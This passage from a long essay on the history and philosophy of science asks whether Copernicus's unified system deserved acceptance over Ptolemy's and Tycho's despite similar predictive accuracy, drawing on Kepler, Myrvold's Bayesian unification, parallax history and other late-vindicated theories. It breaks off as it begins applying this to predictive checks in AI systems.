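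The timing of the retrogressions also follows from the planets' orbital periods. Mars takes 1.88 years to go round the Sun, so in one year it completes 0.53 of a lap while the Earth completes a whole one. The Earth therefore gains 0.47 of a lap each year and overtakes Mars every 2.14 years, which is the observed interval between retrogressions. Jupiter and Saturn move more slowly, so the Earth overtakes them more often, roughly every thirteen months for Jupiter and every twelve and a half for Saturn. Their backward loops also look smaller because they are farther away, as Copernicus pointed out.

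Each tie to the Sun fixes the period of one of a planet's circles and the planet's position on that circle at some starting date. For the five planets, Ptolemy had to make ten such numbers agree with the Sun's motion. In the Copernican system, all ten come from the Earth's single orbit.

Even people who rejected the theory noticed this at the time. *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System* (Blair, 1990) quotes a letter of 1588 in which Tycho complained that Ptolemy's system offered no necessary cause for the way the outer planets are bound to the Sun. Tycho thought a moving Earth absurd but found Copernicus's arrangement far more elegant than Ptolemy's. His praise is better evidence that the merit was visible than anything Rheticus wrote, because Tycho opposed the theory.

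### The distances hidden in Ptolemy's numbers

The new arrangement also yielded the relative distances of the planets, which Ptolemy's theory did not determine by itself. If an astronomer doubles the size of both of Ptolemy's circles for Mars, the deferent and the epicycle, Mars still appears in the same direction at every moment, so observations of its direction determine only the ratio between the circles. Ptolemy gave the epicycle a radius of 39.5 parts and the deferent a radius of 60. To work out how far away Mars was, Ptolemaic astronomers needed a further assumption, such as that the planets' spheres fitted inside one another without gaps.

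For Copernicus, the epicycle of Mars is the Earth's orbit, so its radius of 39.5 parts equals one Earth–Sun distance. Mars is then 60/39.5 = 1.52 Earth–Sun distances from the Sun, which matches the modern value. The same calculation works for Jupiter and Saturn. For Mercury and Venus, the deferent is the Earth's orbit, so their distances are the epicycle's radius divided by 60. The table applies this to all of Ptolemy's radii. Its last two columns show a pattern that Kepler published as a law in 1619.

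| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle (deferent = 60) | Implied distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Modern distance | Period from Kepler's third law, in years | True period, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 22.5 | 0.375 | 0.387 | 0.230 | 0.241 |
| Venus | 43.2 | 0.719 | 0.723 | 0.610 | 0.615 |
| Mars | 39.5 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 5.22 | 5.20 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| Saturn | 6.5 | 9.23 | 9.54 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

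All the numbers in the second column had been in the *Almagest* for fourteen centuries. Copernicus turned them into distances without new observations, by using the Earth's orbit as a common unit. He was proud of this and called it *symmetria*, which literally means "common measure". Gingerich considers it the key word of the most important cosmological chapter in *De revolutionibus*. Copernicus complained that his predecessors' work was like a figure put together from the hands, feet and head of different bodies.

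Under Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its mean distance from the Sun, so the period in years is the distance in Earth–Sun units raised to the power 3/2. Nobody could have found such a law while the distances were set by convention. In Ptolemy's system, the Sun and the deferents of Mercury and Venus also all have a period of one year, although he placed the three bodies at different distances. The pattern is fairly easy to find once the distances are measured from the Sun. Applied to Ptolemy's own ratios, the law gives every period to within 5 per cent.

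The law in turn helped Newton develop his theory of gravity. A planet that moves in a circle of radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre in proportion to r/T². If T² is proportional to r³, the acceleration is proportional to 1/r², which is the inverse-square law. The Copernican system was therefore very fruitful, but an astronomer in 1543 could not have known that it would be. He could have seen that the theory provided a new set of quantities, the planets' relative distances from the Sun, and that the planets' periods increased with these distances, which Copernicus stressed. That was a good reason to look for a law, but it did not guarantee finding the right one, since the same distances also led Kepler to his mistaken theory of the five regular solids.

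### Does unity count as evidence?

Astronomers could see how unified the Copernican system was, but Kuhn thought this gave them no compelling reason to consider it more likely to be true. In a 1977 essay he listed five standards that scientists use in choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He regarded them as values, which reasonable people may interpret and weigh differently. In 1543 the two systems were about equally accurate and covered the same phenomena. The Copernican system was inconsistent with the physics of the day and had not yet proved fruitful, and which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Kuhn's standards therefore don't settle which one astronomers should have chosen. He had earlier written that the new harmonies could appeal only to a "limited and perhaps irrational subgroup of mathematical astronomers".

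The philosophers Imre Lakatos and Elie Zahar disagreed with him in *Why did Copernicus's research programme supersede Ptolemy's?*, which began as a 1973 talk for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls Lakatos's method a radical revision of Karl Popper's way of telling science from non-science. Lakatos judged research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters will not give up and a protective belt of further assumptions that they change when predictions fail. It is progressive if the changes lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of these predictions are correct. If the changes only account for facts that others have found, the programme is degenerating.

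Used this way, the method is of little help in 1543, because a new programme has no record to judge. Zahar therefore proposed that a well-known fact can also count as new if the scientist did not design the theory to fit it. His model case was Einstein's general relativity, which accounted for a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Lakatos and Zahar argued that by this standard, the retrogressions and other familiar facts supported Copernicus's theory from the start. Thomason replied in 1992 that Copernicus knew about the retrogressions and certainly meant to account for them.

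Crupi tries to save the argument by leaving the scientist's intentions out of it. On his definition, an observed fact F strongly confirms a theory T if three conditions hold:

- F follows from T together with some other observed facts, E.
- F does not follow from T alone.
- E and F are logically independent of each other.

Suppose an astronomer has once seen Mars 90 degrees from the Sun in the sky. On the Copernican core, a planet closer to the Sun than the Earth never appears that far from it, so Mars must orbit outside the Earth and must therefore appear to move backward when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. This can't be inferred from the Ptolemaic core, which for Crupi includes little more than a resting Earth circled by planets with a few combined circular motions. Ptolemy's complete theory does yield the backward motion, but only because he built it in. Crupi lists nine known facts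 that can be inferred in this way from the Copernican core but not from the Ptolemaic one. Most of them concern how often, how far and when the various planets move backward.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed a more mechanical standard in 1994. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the accidental errors in its data along with the real pattern, and it will then predict new data less well than its fit would suggest. Forster and Sober correct for this with a formula from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

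AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

The score is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of adjustable parameters and L is the probability the model assigns to the data at the best-fitting parameter values. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter is worth having only if it raises ln L by more than 1.

We can try this on the stripped-down models with eleven and six circles. For each planet, Ptolemy needs the ratio of the two circles and a period and starting position for each circle, which makes five parameters. With two more for the Sun, he has 27. Copernicus needs a size, a period and a starting position for each of the five planets, plus two parameters for the Earth, which makes 17. If both models fit equally well, Copernicus's score is better by 20, and Ptolemy's model could match it only by making the data about 22,000 times as probable. But this count treats the ten ties to the Sun as parameters that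 Ptolemy fitted to the data, when he stated them as rules. With those rules included in the model, he also has 17 parameters. The scores are then equal, and we cannot use the formula to decide whether it matters that Copernicus could explain the rules.

Myrvold argues that it does matter. His account is Bayesian, meaning that he represents degrees of reasonable belief as probabilities and uses the rules of probability to update them. He measures how much two facts tell us about each other by

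I(e₁, e₂) = log₂ [Pr(e₁ given e₂) / Pr(e₁)].

A hypothesis h unifies the two facts to the extent that they tell us more about each other if h is true:

U(e₁, e₂; h) = I(e₁, e₂ given h) − I(e₁, e₂).

He then proves that the two facts together give h the support from e₁, plus the support from e₂, plus U. The extra support follows from the rules of probability, so there is no need to assume that nature is simple.

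Suppose, for illustration, that an astronomer has measured neither the period of Mars nor the interval between its retrogressions, and thinks 100 values of each are equally likely. In the general Ptolemaic framework, the period does not constrain the interval, so the chance of getting both observed values is 1 in 10,000. In the Copernican framework, the period fixes the interval, so the chance is 1 in 100. Together, the two facts therefore favour Copernicus by 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits, although neither favours him by itself. The other planets add to this advantage.

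A Ptolemaic astronomer could answer that his theory includes the rule about the Sun and so fixes the interval just as well. Myrvold replies that the theory with the rule is a special case of the general framework, and that nobody would have had much reason to expect that case before looking at the planets. It should therefore get only a small part of the framework's initial probability, which offsets about as much as it later gains by fitting the facts. This reply seems right, and it explains what was wrong with Ptolemy's rules better than a count of parameters does. But the calculation favours Copernicus only for someone who initially thinks a moving Earth about as probable as a resting one. Myrvold acknowledges that an astronomer could have had reasons from physics to think a moving Earth much less probable.

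### Tycho's system as a rival

The arguments so far favour Copernicus over Ptolemy, but not over Tycho. In Tycho's compromise, published in 1588, the Sun carries the other planets round a resting Earth. Their spacing is exactly the same as in the Copernican system, with Mars again 1.52 Earth–Sun distances from the Sun. Retrogressions occur at opposition for the same geometrical reason, and the stripped-down model again has six circles and 17 parameters. Myrvold acknowledges that his argument about the retrogressions supports Tycho as much as Copernicus, and Gingerich grants that most of the advantages Copernicus claimed belong equally to Tycho's arrangement.

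Crupi does not accept this. He counts Tycho's system as a variant of Ptolemy's, because the planets trace the same paths round the Earth in both, and concludes that it is not strongly confirmed by his nine facts. This is the weakest part of his argument. His test depends on which claims belong to a theory's core, and Tycho's central claim is that the planets circle the Sun. If we put that claim in the core, an astronomer can derive the retrogressions from it just as a Copernican would. The nine facts therefore support the claim that Tycho and Copernicus shared, but give hardly any support to the claim that the Earth moves.

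Copernicus's system kept one advantage over Tycho's, which Gingerich thinks was perhaps its most attractive feature. All the planets circle the Sun in the order of their periods, and the Earth's period of a year puts it between Venus at seven and a half months and Mars at nearly twenty-three. Tycho's Earth is at rest, so it has no place in this order. Kepler's third law made the Earth's exception more awkward, though nobody could have used that argument before 1619. In Tycho's system the Sun's yearly orbit round the Earth fits the same law as the planets' orbits round the Sun, but the Moon's orbit round the Earth does not. Tycho thought the Sun was about twenty times as far away as the Moon, and at that ratio the law gives the Moon a period of about four days instead of twenty-seven. A follower of Tycho would have had to call the Sun's agreement with the law a coincidence.

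In 1543, however, Tycho had not yet been born, so anyone who wanted the planets to circle the Sun had only Copernicus's theory to choose. Tycho reached his own system by starting from that theory. Lecturing in Copenhagen in 1574, he promised to keep Copernicus's numbers and show how they could work with the Earth at rest. Blair thinks Tycho devised his system precisely to preserve the explanatory power he admired in the Copernican one. If astronomers had thrown out *De revolutionibus* for failing to beat Ptolemy's predictions, they would have lost the parts that Tycho thought were right.

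### The case against a moving Earth

Nearly everything people in the sixteenth century knew about motion supported Ptolemy's theory. Myrvold's account can include this support in the initial probabilities. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, criticise him for taking too narrow a view of evidence and want to include observations from outside a theory's intended domain. For a theory of the planets, these would include the behaviour of falling weights and cannonballs, which seemed to be strong evidence against Copernicus.

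Blair collects Tycho's arguments against a moving Earth. Tycho thought the Earth was a heavy, dense and sluggish body, unsuited to rapid motion. If it turned, a cannonball fired in the direction of the turning should travel farther than one fired the opposite way, and a lead ball dropped from a tower should not land at its foot. Tycho also took the Bible to say that the Earth stands still. His Copernican correspondent Christoph Rothmann suggested that the prophets had adapted their language to ordinary people, but Tycho rejected this. Gingerich adds the problem of how a moving Earth could keep the Moon with it. Copernicus had tried to describe the Earth's motion as natural, but he had no physics that could answer the physical objections.

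Tycho's strongest argument was about the size of the stars. He had looked repeatedly for the yearly shift in their positions that Aristarchus's critics had expected, without finding it, and he worked out what would follow if the stars were too far away for the shift to be seen. He calculated that the theory required a distance of 7,850,000 Earth radii. A star of middling brightness seemed to him to be about one arcminute across, so at that distance it would have to be as large as the Earth's orbit, and the brightest stars would be two or three times larger still. We now know that the width he saw was an illusion produced by the eye and the atmosphere, but he had no way of knowing this, and his geometry was correct.

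Some of his other arguments were weaker. He argued that comets would show retrograde motion if the Earth moved, and that they did not. But his own system had the same problem, as Blair points out, because comets circling the Sun should show retrograde motion there too. Still, an astronomer who weighed everything fairly in the 1590s could have concluded that the planets circled the Sun and the Earth stood still, accepting what the unity of the Copernican system supported and rejecting the part that conflicted with physics.

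### The danger of hindsight

*De revolutionibus* had many features that its readers might have taken as signs of truth. We know which of these features later mattered, and it is easy to assume that people judging the book in 1543 knew too. The essay *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* repeats the myth of epicycles upon epicycles, but it is good on this point. It argues that most of its own readers would not have accepted the theory on the evidence of the time.

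Tycho praised the unity of Copernicus's system in his letters, so philosophers did not read that virtue back into the period. He praised Copernicus just as warmly for getting rid of the equant, which he considered a sin against the first principles of astronomy. McAllister, in *Scientists' Aesthetic Preferences Among Theories* (1996), argues that Copernicus won followers through this kind of beauty, because his theory satisfied standards that astronomers had held for centuries. On this view, the theory's appeal was conservative. It was also mistaken, since the planets do not move uniformly in circles, and Kepler made progress by giving up the standard Copernicus had worked to meet. Copernicus also thought it fitting that the Sun should sit in the middle like a lamp in a temple. A judge in 1543 who wanted to reward something other than accuracy would have found the same people recommending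 uniform motion, the dignity of the Sun and the linking of the orbits, often in the same book.

Myrvold's argument gives a reason for picking out the last of these without relying on hindsight. The Earth's orbit made one fact about a planet a guide to another, for all five planets, which uniform circular motion did not do, and anyone with the *Almagest* could have checked this. But the same was already true in Ptolemy's time. Gingerich sees no astronomical reason why somebody could not have defended a Sun-centred system centuries earlier, and Crupi concedes that the ancient astronomers' failure to adopt one is a problem for his view. If the evidence was so good, competent people overlooked it or thought other considerations outweighed it for fourteen hundred years. They may have been wrong, but they had a reason: no theory of motion they knew allowed the Earth to move, and the geometry of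 the planets could not remove that objection.

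## How long the tests took, and how typical the case is

Patel puts the verification loop for a moving Earth at about two thousand years. He counts from the third century BC, when Aristarchus's critics objected that the stars showed no yearly shift, to 1838, when the German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel measured one. The argument's third step is that major theories often face something similar. That depends on what caused the delay, since a theory can go unconfirmed for a long time even if its predictions are never worse than its rivals'.

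Four observations did most of the work of separating the systems. (An arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute.)

| Year | Observation | Evidence against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1610 | Venus goes through every phase from crescent to full | Ptolemy's placing of Venus | Copernicus's system and Tycho's |
| 1631 | Mercury crosses the Sun close to where Kepler's tables put it | The older tables, including the Copernican ones | Kepler's ellipses, with either the Sun or the Earth at rest |
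| 1729 | Stars shift by up to 20 arcseconds in the course of a year | An Earth at rest | A moving Earth |
| 1838 | One star shifts by a third of an arcsecond against its neighbours | An Earth at rest | A moving Earth |

### The phases of Venus

In Ptolemy's system the epicycle of Venus always lies between the Earth and the Sun, so the planet's sunlit side mostly faces away from us and we could never see it full. If Venus circles the Sun, it should look small and round when it is on the far side. Galileo saw it that way when he began to watch it through his telescope around the end of September 1610. By 30 December, when he described the changes to his former pupil Benedetto Castelli, Venus looked much larger, and its lit part had narrowed to a half-disc and begun to turn into a crescent.

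Once Galileo had a telescope, the test took three months. No number of planetary longitudes could have replaced it. If an astronomer enlarges both of Ptolemy's circles for Venus in proportion until the centre of the epicycle falls on the Sun, Venus circles the Sun and shows every phase. This version predicts all the same longitudes as Ptolemy's but different phases.

Measuring the distance to Mars could also have decided between Ptolemy and Copernicus. In Ptolemy's system, Mars is always farther from Earth than the Sun is, while in Copernicus's it comes to about half the Sun's distance. Tycho tried to measure the distance from the small shift in Mars's apparent position between evening and morning. He expected a shift of several arcminutes, but it is really less than half of one, too small for his instruments to measure. According to Gingerich, Tycho at first found no shift and concluded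 against Copernicus. Two years later he corrected for the bending of light in the atmosphere, using a table whose error happened to equal the shift he was looking for, and concluded against Ptolemy.

The phases of Venus did not help anyone choose between Copernicus and Tycho, because the two systems predict the same result for every observation of the Sun, the Moon and the planets (Graney 2011, *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*).

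Patel writes that Copernicus's theory predicted the phases before Galileo saw them, and that Tycho's system implied them too. Copernicus's theory did imply them if Venus is a dark body lit by the Sun, but he never drew that conclusion. Rosen (1965), in *Copernicus on the Phases and the Light of the Planets*, examined what Copernicus wrote. *De revolutionibus* mentions the phases only in reporting a dispute between two groups who both put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus does not take a side. Plato's followers argued that Venus must lie beyond the Sun, because if it were closer it would not look fully round. Ptolemy's followers replied that the planets shine by their own light or by sunlight they absorb.

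Rosen traces the story that Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus to John Keill, an Oxford astronomer, who printed it in 1718 under the label "The Prophecy of Copernicus". In 1846 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, used the story to convey how bold the prediction of Neptune had been. Within a year, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan had shown that there was no evidence for the story. A misprint in the first edition of *De revolutionibus*, "we say" for "they say", also led Galileo to think that Copernicus himself believed the planets were luminous or transparent. Castelli worked out the phases from the Copernican system in a letter of 5 December 1610, but Galileo had been watching them for two months by then. Someone judging the system in 1543 would have had no prediction of the phases to record and check later.

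### Kepler's tables and the transit of 1631

Kepler published his *Rudolphine Tables* in 1627. *William Crabtree's Venus transit observation* (Kollerstrom, 2004) reports that the tables made planetary positions about ten times more accurate. In 1629 Kepler told astronomers to watch for Mercury crossing the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. Mercury was a severe test because earlier tables had misplaced it by as much as 10 degrees. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi projected the Sun's image onto a screen in a dark room in Paris. The planet looked so small that he nearly mistook it for a sunspot.

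The entry *Gassendi, Pierre* (2007), in the Biographical Encyclopedia of Astronomers, gives the errors as 14 arcminutes for Kepler's tables, 5 degrees for the Prutenic tables and over 7 degrees for those of Longomontanus, who had been Tycho's assistant. The philosopher George Smith, in a lecture from his course *Philosophy 167* (2014), gives 13 arcminutes for Kepler, over 1 degree for the Dutch Copernican Philips Lansbergen and over 4 degrees for Longomontanus. The two accounts disagree about Longomontanus, but in both, Kepler's tables were at least seventeen times as accurate as his.

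The Prutenic tables put the Sun at the centre, and they missed by 5 degrees. The transit was evidence for Kepler's version of the theory, especially the ellipse. Smith calls the transit the turning point, after which very few serious astronomers did without ellipses. Most of them still replaced Kepler's rule for how a planet's speed varies along the ellipse with an equant at the empty focus. The transit also did not show that the Earth moves, since an astronomer could keep Kepler's ellipses around the Sun and have the Sun circle the Earth.

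Another test came in 1639, when Jeremiah Horrocks, a young English astronomer, realised that Kepler's tables implied a transit of Venus that year. Kepler had not noticed it because he never prepared an almanac for 1639. The predicted time was nine hours too early, and the predicted latitude of Venus was off by about an arcminute. Gingerich (2005) lists five more transits of Mercury between 1651 and 1697 that allowed astronomers to compare rival tables. In one sense, heliocentrism took eighty-four years to predict clearly better than its rivals. But the theory that did so was Kepler's, which was more accurate than its rivals from the start.

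### Aberration, parallax and the year 1838

In 1674 Robert Hooke, the English experimenter, wrote that nobody had yet found certain evidence for either the Copernican system or Tycho's. He proposed to settle the matter by measuring stellar parallax, the yearly shift in a star's position that a moving Earth should produce. He cut a hole in the roof of his lodgings, pointed a fixed telescope at the star Gamma Draconis, and announced a parallax of about 30 arcseconds. That figure was far too large, since even the nearest stars have parallaxes of about one arcsecond or less. According to *The History of Astrometry* (2012), even Tycho's best accuracy, about 20 arcseconds, was twenty times too poor to detect them.

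James Bradley, later Astronomer Royal, was looking for the parallax of the same star in the 1720s when he found that it moved in a way parallax could not explain. He worked out why after seeing the vane on a boat's mast change direction whenever the boat turned. Starlight seems to come from slightly ahead of a moving observer, much as falling rain does to someone walking. Astronomers call this shift the aberration of starlight. Its largest value, in radians, is the Earth's speed divided by the speed of light. With modern values this is 30 kilometres a second divided by 300,000, or one ten-thousandth of a radian, which is about 20 arcseconds. The shift does not depend on the star's distance, and it is about seventy times as large as the parallax Bessel found in 1838. Bradley announced his discovery in 1729, and *The History of Astrometry* describes it as the first direct proof that the Earth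 moves.

Bessel had a better telescope and chose a star, 61 Cygni, whose unusually fast motion across the sky suggested that it was close. He found a parallax of 0.314 arcseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.020, and the modern value is 0.286. *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited* (Reid and Menten, 2020) recalculates his result from the original measurements.

His rival Wilhelm von Struve had already published a figure of 0.125 arcseconds for Vega, which is almost exactly right, but only by luck. Struve had measured the star's position in two directions. One set of measurements gave a parallax of 0.252 and the other gave an impossible −0.225, and the figure he published was their weighted average. When he had more data, he dropped the second set and announced 0.261, twice the correct value. Judging the two announcements by the amount of data behind them would therefore have favored the less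 accurate one.

Patel says that a naive falsificationist, who gives up a theory only when an observation contradicts it, would have had to wait until 1838 to know that Tycho was wrong. That date is at least 109 years too late, because Bradley's aberration counts against an Earth at rest just as parallax does. Newton's physics had counted against an Earth at rest since 1687, because under its laws a massive Sun could not circle a much lighter Earth.

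On a stricter view, the question was not settled even in 1838. Gingerich imagines that Cardinal Bellarmine, the theologian who asked in 1615 for a true demonstration that the Earth moves, might have explained parallax by giving each star a tiny epicycle with a period of one year. A falsificationist who allows such repairs need never consider the question settled, but without them it could have been settled in 1729.

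Patel's underlying point still holds after the correction, because astronomers had stopped waiting before either date. Gingerich notes that Bessel's result prompted no grand celebrations, because Newton's physics had already convinced astronomers that the Earth moves. The Catholic Church dropped *De revolutionibus* from the 1835 edition of its list of prohibited books, three years before Bessel published. By Gingerich's account, the Church was persuaded by a claimed detection of parallax that later proved false.

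### Predicting worse, predicting the same, and having no test

In Patel's and Nielsen's stories, judges could not tell from predictions which theory was right, but the reasons differ. Sometimes the correct theory predicts worse than its rival, sometimes the two predict the same, and sometimes they disagree about something nobody can yet measure. A predictive check misleads the judge only in the first case. In the other two it fails to separate the theories, and a judge who relies on it will keep both unless he requires a new theory to predict better than the established one.

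The history of the Copernican system includes all of these. It predicted planetary longitudes about as well as Ptolemy's system, and no observation of the planets could distinguish it from Tycho's. The stellar parallax it implied was far too small to measure until the nineteenth century. However, its predictions about the stars did seem worse. Tycho objected, as the last section described, that stars as distant as Copernicus needed would have to be absurdly large. According to *Whence Tycho's Case against Copernicus?* (2023), this argument carried weight until at least the later seventeenth century.

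The telescope did not remove the objection at first, because early telescopes showed stars as small discs. Graney reports that the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured these discs in 1651 and reached the same conclusion as Tycho. Some Copernicans could only answer that God was great enough to make enormous stars. The explanation came from Horrocks, who had watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades. The stars vanished all at once, but discs of the size people saw should have faded gradually, so the discs did not show the stars' true size. Tao's claim that the correct theory started out worse is therefore defensible for the stars, or for cannonballs and falling weights, but he applied it to the planets.

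Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory is the clearest modern example of a theory that makes the same predictions as its rival. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was a vibration in a medium, the ether, and that the Earth's motion through the ether should make the speed of light vary slightly with direction. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no such variation in 1887. Lorentz explained this by supposing that motion through the ether shortens objects and slows processes, and he arrived at the same equations that Einstein derived in 1905 without an ether. Patel said in his interview with Nielsen that no experiment could tell the two interpretations apart.

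Nielsen disagreed, citing measurements made around 1940 on muons, short-lived particles that cosmic rays produce high in the atmosphere. A muon lasts about 2.2 millionths of a second, in which light travels only 660 metres, yet many muons reach the ground. According to relativity, a muon moving at 99.5 per cent of the speed of light lasts ten times as long as one at rest. The measurements refute any theory in which moving clocks keep their normal rate. But Lorentz's theory in its developed form predicts that the muon's decay slows by the same factor, so Patel was right the first time. Physicists gave up the ether because it no longer explained anything, much as they gave up Tycho's resting Earth.

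William Prout's hypothesis comes closer to what Tao described. Prout, an English chemist, proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Many of them nearly are, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. His followers first blamed impurities, which no chemist could remove. They then proposed a unit of half hydrogen's weight, which fit 35.5 but not the more accurate 35.46 measured later. Patel calls this a verification loop that was actively hostile to the correct theory for most of a century. Chlorine's atomic weight is not close to a whole number because chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. About three quarters of the atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which averages out at about 35.5.

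Prout's theory can only loosely be called correct, though. His claim about the weights that chemists measured was false, but the idea that atoms consist of a whole number of similar units survived. A predictive check would have justified rejecting the claim but not discarding the idea. A different kind of check gave a reason to keep the idea. In 1901 the physicist Robert Strutt calculated that the odds against so many weights falling near whole numbers by chance were about a thousand to one.

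Darwin had no mechanism of heredity, which left a gap in his explanation and led to a wrong prediction. Most naturalists assumed that offspring blend their parents' traits. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out in 1867 that a rare useful variation would then lose half its strength in each generation, leaving less than a thousandth after ten, so selection would have nothing to act on. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that the planet was too young for evolution as slow as Darwin's. Despite these objections, most biologists accepted within about fifteen years of On the Origin of Species that species share ancestors, although many doubted natural selection until well into the twentieth century.

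So correct theories sometimes fail predictive checks. In these cases they failed because people were mistaken about something outside the theory: how wide the stars are, whether a chemically pure element contains one kind of atom, how traits pass to offspring, or how the Earth cools. A judge can at least look for such mistakes by asking which assumptions behind a failed prediction have independent support.

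By the 1840s, Uranus had strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory, with its long axis turning 43 arcseconds a century more than predicted. Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, which astronomers named Vulcan and never found. Nielsen concludes that nobody could have known beforehand which response was right.

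That seems true, but in both episodes there was one theory, with no rival yet, and the question was what to blame for its errors. Neither shows a better theory predicting worse than its rival. Astronomers could also look for each proposed planet at once. They found Neptune on the first night of searching, and decades of failure to find Vulcan were good evidence that it did not exist. Nielsen gives a more typical example from the 1990s, when two Pioneer spacecraft were not quite where they should have been. Some physicists hoped for a new theory of gravity, but the cause turned out to be the craft giving off slightly more heat in one direction than another.

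### Theories that passed at once

The same 43 arcseconds gave general relativity one of the fastest successes in the history of science. For each orbit, Einstein's theory adds an angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's mean radius and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this comes to half a millionth of a radian. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Einstein did this calculation in November 1915, the month in which he completed the theory, and there was no number in it that he could adjust to get the right answer.

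Newton's theory also had a quick test, which Patel contrasts with Darwin's slow accumulation of evidence. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should fall towards the Earth with an acceleration 60², or 3,600, times smaller than an apple's. An apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, so the Moon should accelerate at about 0.0027 metres per second squared. Calculating the Moon's acceleration from its orbital radius r and its period T of 27.3 days, with the formula 4π²r/T², gives the same value.

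Even here the check could mislead, again because of a mistake outside the theory. William Whiston, who succeeded Newton as professor at Cambridge, reported that Newton's first attempt had failed because he had used too small a figure for the size of the Earth.

Counting Kepler's ellipses, three of the largest advances in the theory of the planets and gravity made better predictions than their rivals as soon as anyone did the calculations. Tao's "often" may still be right, but the pattern he describes is not the rule even in the field his example comes from.

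Smith says that scientists usually adopt a position on strong initial evidence, and that really compelling evidence tends to arrive a generation or two later. Kepler's ellipse after 1631 fits this pattern well. The length of a verification loop therefore depends on whether we measure it to the point when scientists have good reason to adopt a theory or to the point when no reasonable doubt is left. Patel's figure of two thousand years uses the second endpoint.

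### Attractive ideas that were wrong

Kepler's theory of the regular solids nested between the planets' spheres also bears on whether Copernicus gives us a reason to be patient with theories that fit badly. (Tao puts the cube between the Earth and Mars, but Kepler put a dodecahedron there and the cube between Jupiter and Saturn.) Each sphere was thick enough to contain the planet's whole orbit. The tetrahedron between Mars and Jupiter requires Jupiter's least distance from the Sun to be 3 times Mars's greatest distance, and the modern figure is 2.97. The dodecahedron requires Mars's least distance to be 1.26 times the Earth's greatest, but the modern figure is 1.36.

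The theory was beautiful and roughly accurate, and it explained why there were exactly six planets, which Copernicus had not done. It deserved patience by the standards that favour Copernicus over Ptolemy, but it was wrong, and more time would not have changed that.

Bode's law shows the opposite danger, that a wrong idea can pass its early tests. The rule puts the planets at distances of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, with the Earth's distance as 1, where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. (Mercury gets 0.4 alone.) It predicted an object at 2.8, between Mars and Jupiter, where no planet was known, and Ceres, found in 1801, lies at 2.77. For Uranus, which William Herschel found in 1781, it gave 19.6, and the true distance was 19.2. These were better predictions of new objects than any Copernicus could offer in his lifetime. But the rule failed for Neptune, giving 38.8 when the true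 distance is 30.1. Tao observes that Kepler's third law, like Bode's rule, rested on only six data points, and that Kepler was lucky it held.

### Why the late winners are easier to remember

Historians of science often write about theories that looked bad but turned out right, because those make good stories, while most of the ones that turned out wrong are forgotten. Edmond Halley proposed that the Earth was a hollow shell, to explain odd compass readings. We remember this proposal only because he was right about so much else, including the return of his comet.

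Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which 10 are correct, and that 5 of the correct theories start out predicting worse than the theory they aim to replace, in line with Tao's "often". Suppose that 90 per cent of the incorrect ones, or 891, also start out worse. Of the 896 theories that start out worse, 5 are correct, or about one in 180. Of the other 104, 5 are correct, or about one in 21. Rejecting every theory that starts out worse would therefore discard half of the correct theories, but the proportion of correct theories among those left would be nearly five times the original one in 100.

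So the third step can be true even if poor early predictions are a strong sign that a theory is wrong. If one of the 5 lost theories was as important as heliocentrism, losing it might do more harm than the check did good. But tolerating bad predictions in order to keep it would mean keeping the other 891 as well.

Studies of citations are the nearest thing to systematic evidence. Researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other scientists ignore it for years and then suddenly begin to cite it. The famous case is Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on heredity in peas, which contained the answer to Jenkin's objection but got little notice from biologists until 1900. Qing Ke and colleagues looked for the pattern in 22 million papers in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). Earlier studies had suggested that sleeping beauties were rare, but Ke and colleagues found that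 they were not exceptional. They found delays of every length, with no sharp line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many sleeping beauties became important in a different field from the one in which they first appeared.

This supports Tao's remark that an idea's value depends on what other people later do with it. It supports the third step much less, because citations measure attention, not accuracy. Mendel's ratios were correct in 1866, and anyone who had grown the peas could have confirmed them within a few seasons. A direct test of the third step would need a list of major theories, chosen by a rule that did not depend on their histories, and a record of how well each one predicted compared with its rivals in the year it appeared.

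## What a predictive check selects in an AI system

Copernicus's system predicted the planets' positions about as well as Ptolemy's did, so in 1543 a short-term predictive check would have given little basis for choosing between them. The argument's fourth step is that anyone who selects ideas by such checks would discard theories like Copernicus's. Whether a check would have discarded his depends on the exact rule and on what the judge applies it to.

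Suppose a judge has several candidate theories and N measurements that nobody used in building them, which machine-learning researchers call held-out data. Measurement j gives a planet's position yⱼ on date xⱼ, for which theory T predicts the position T(xⱼ). The theory's error is the average squared difference between the two:

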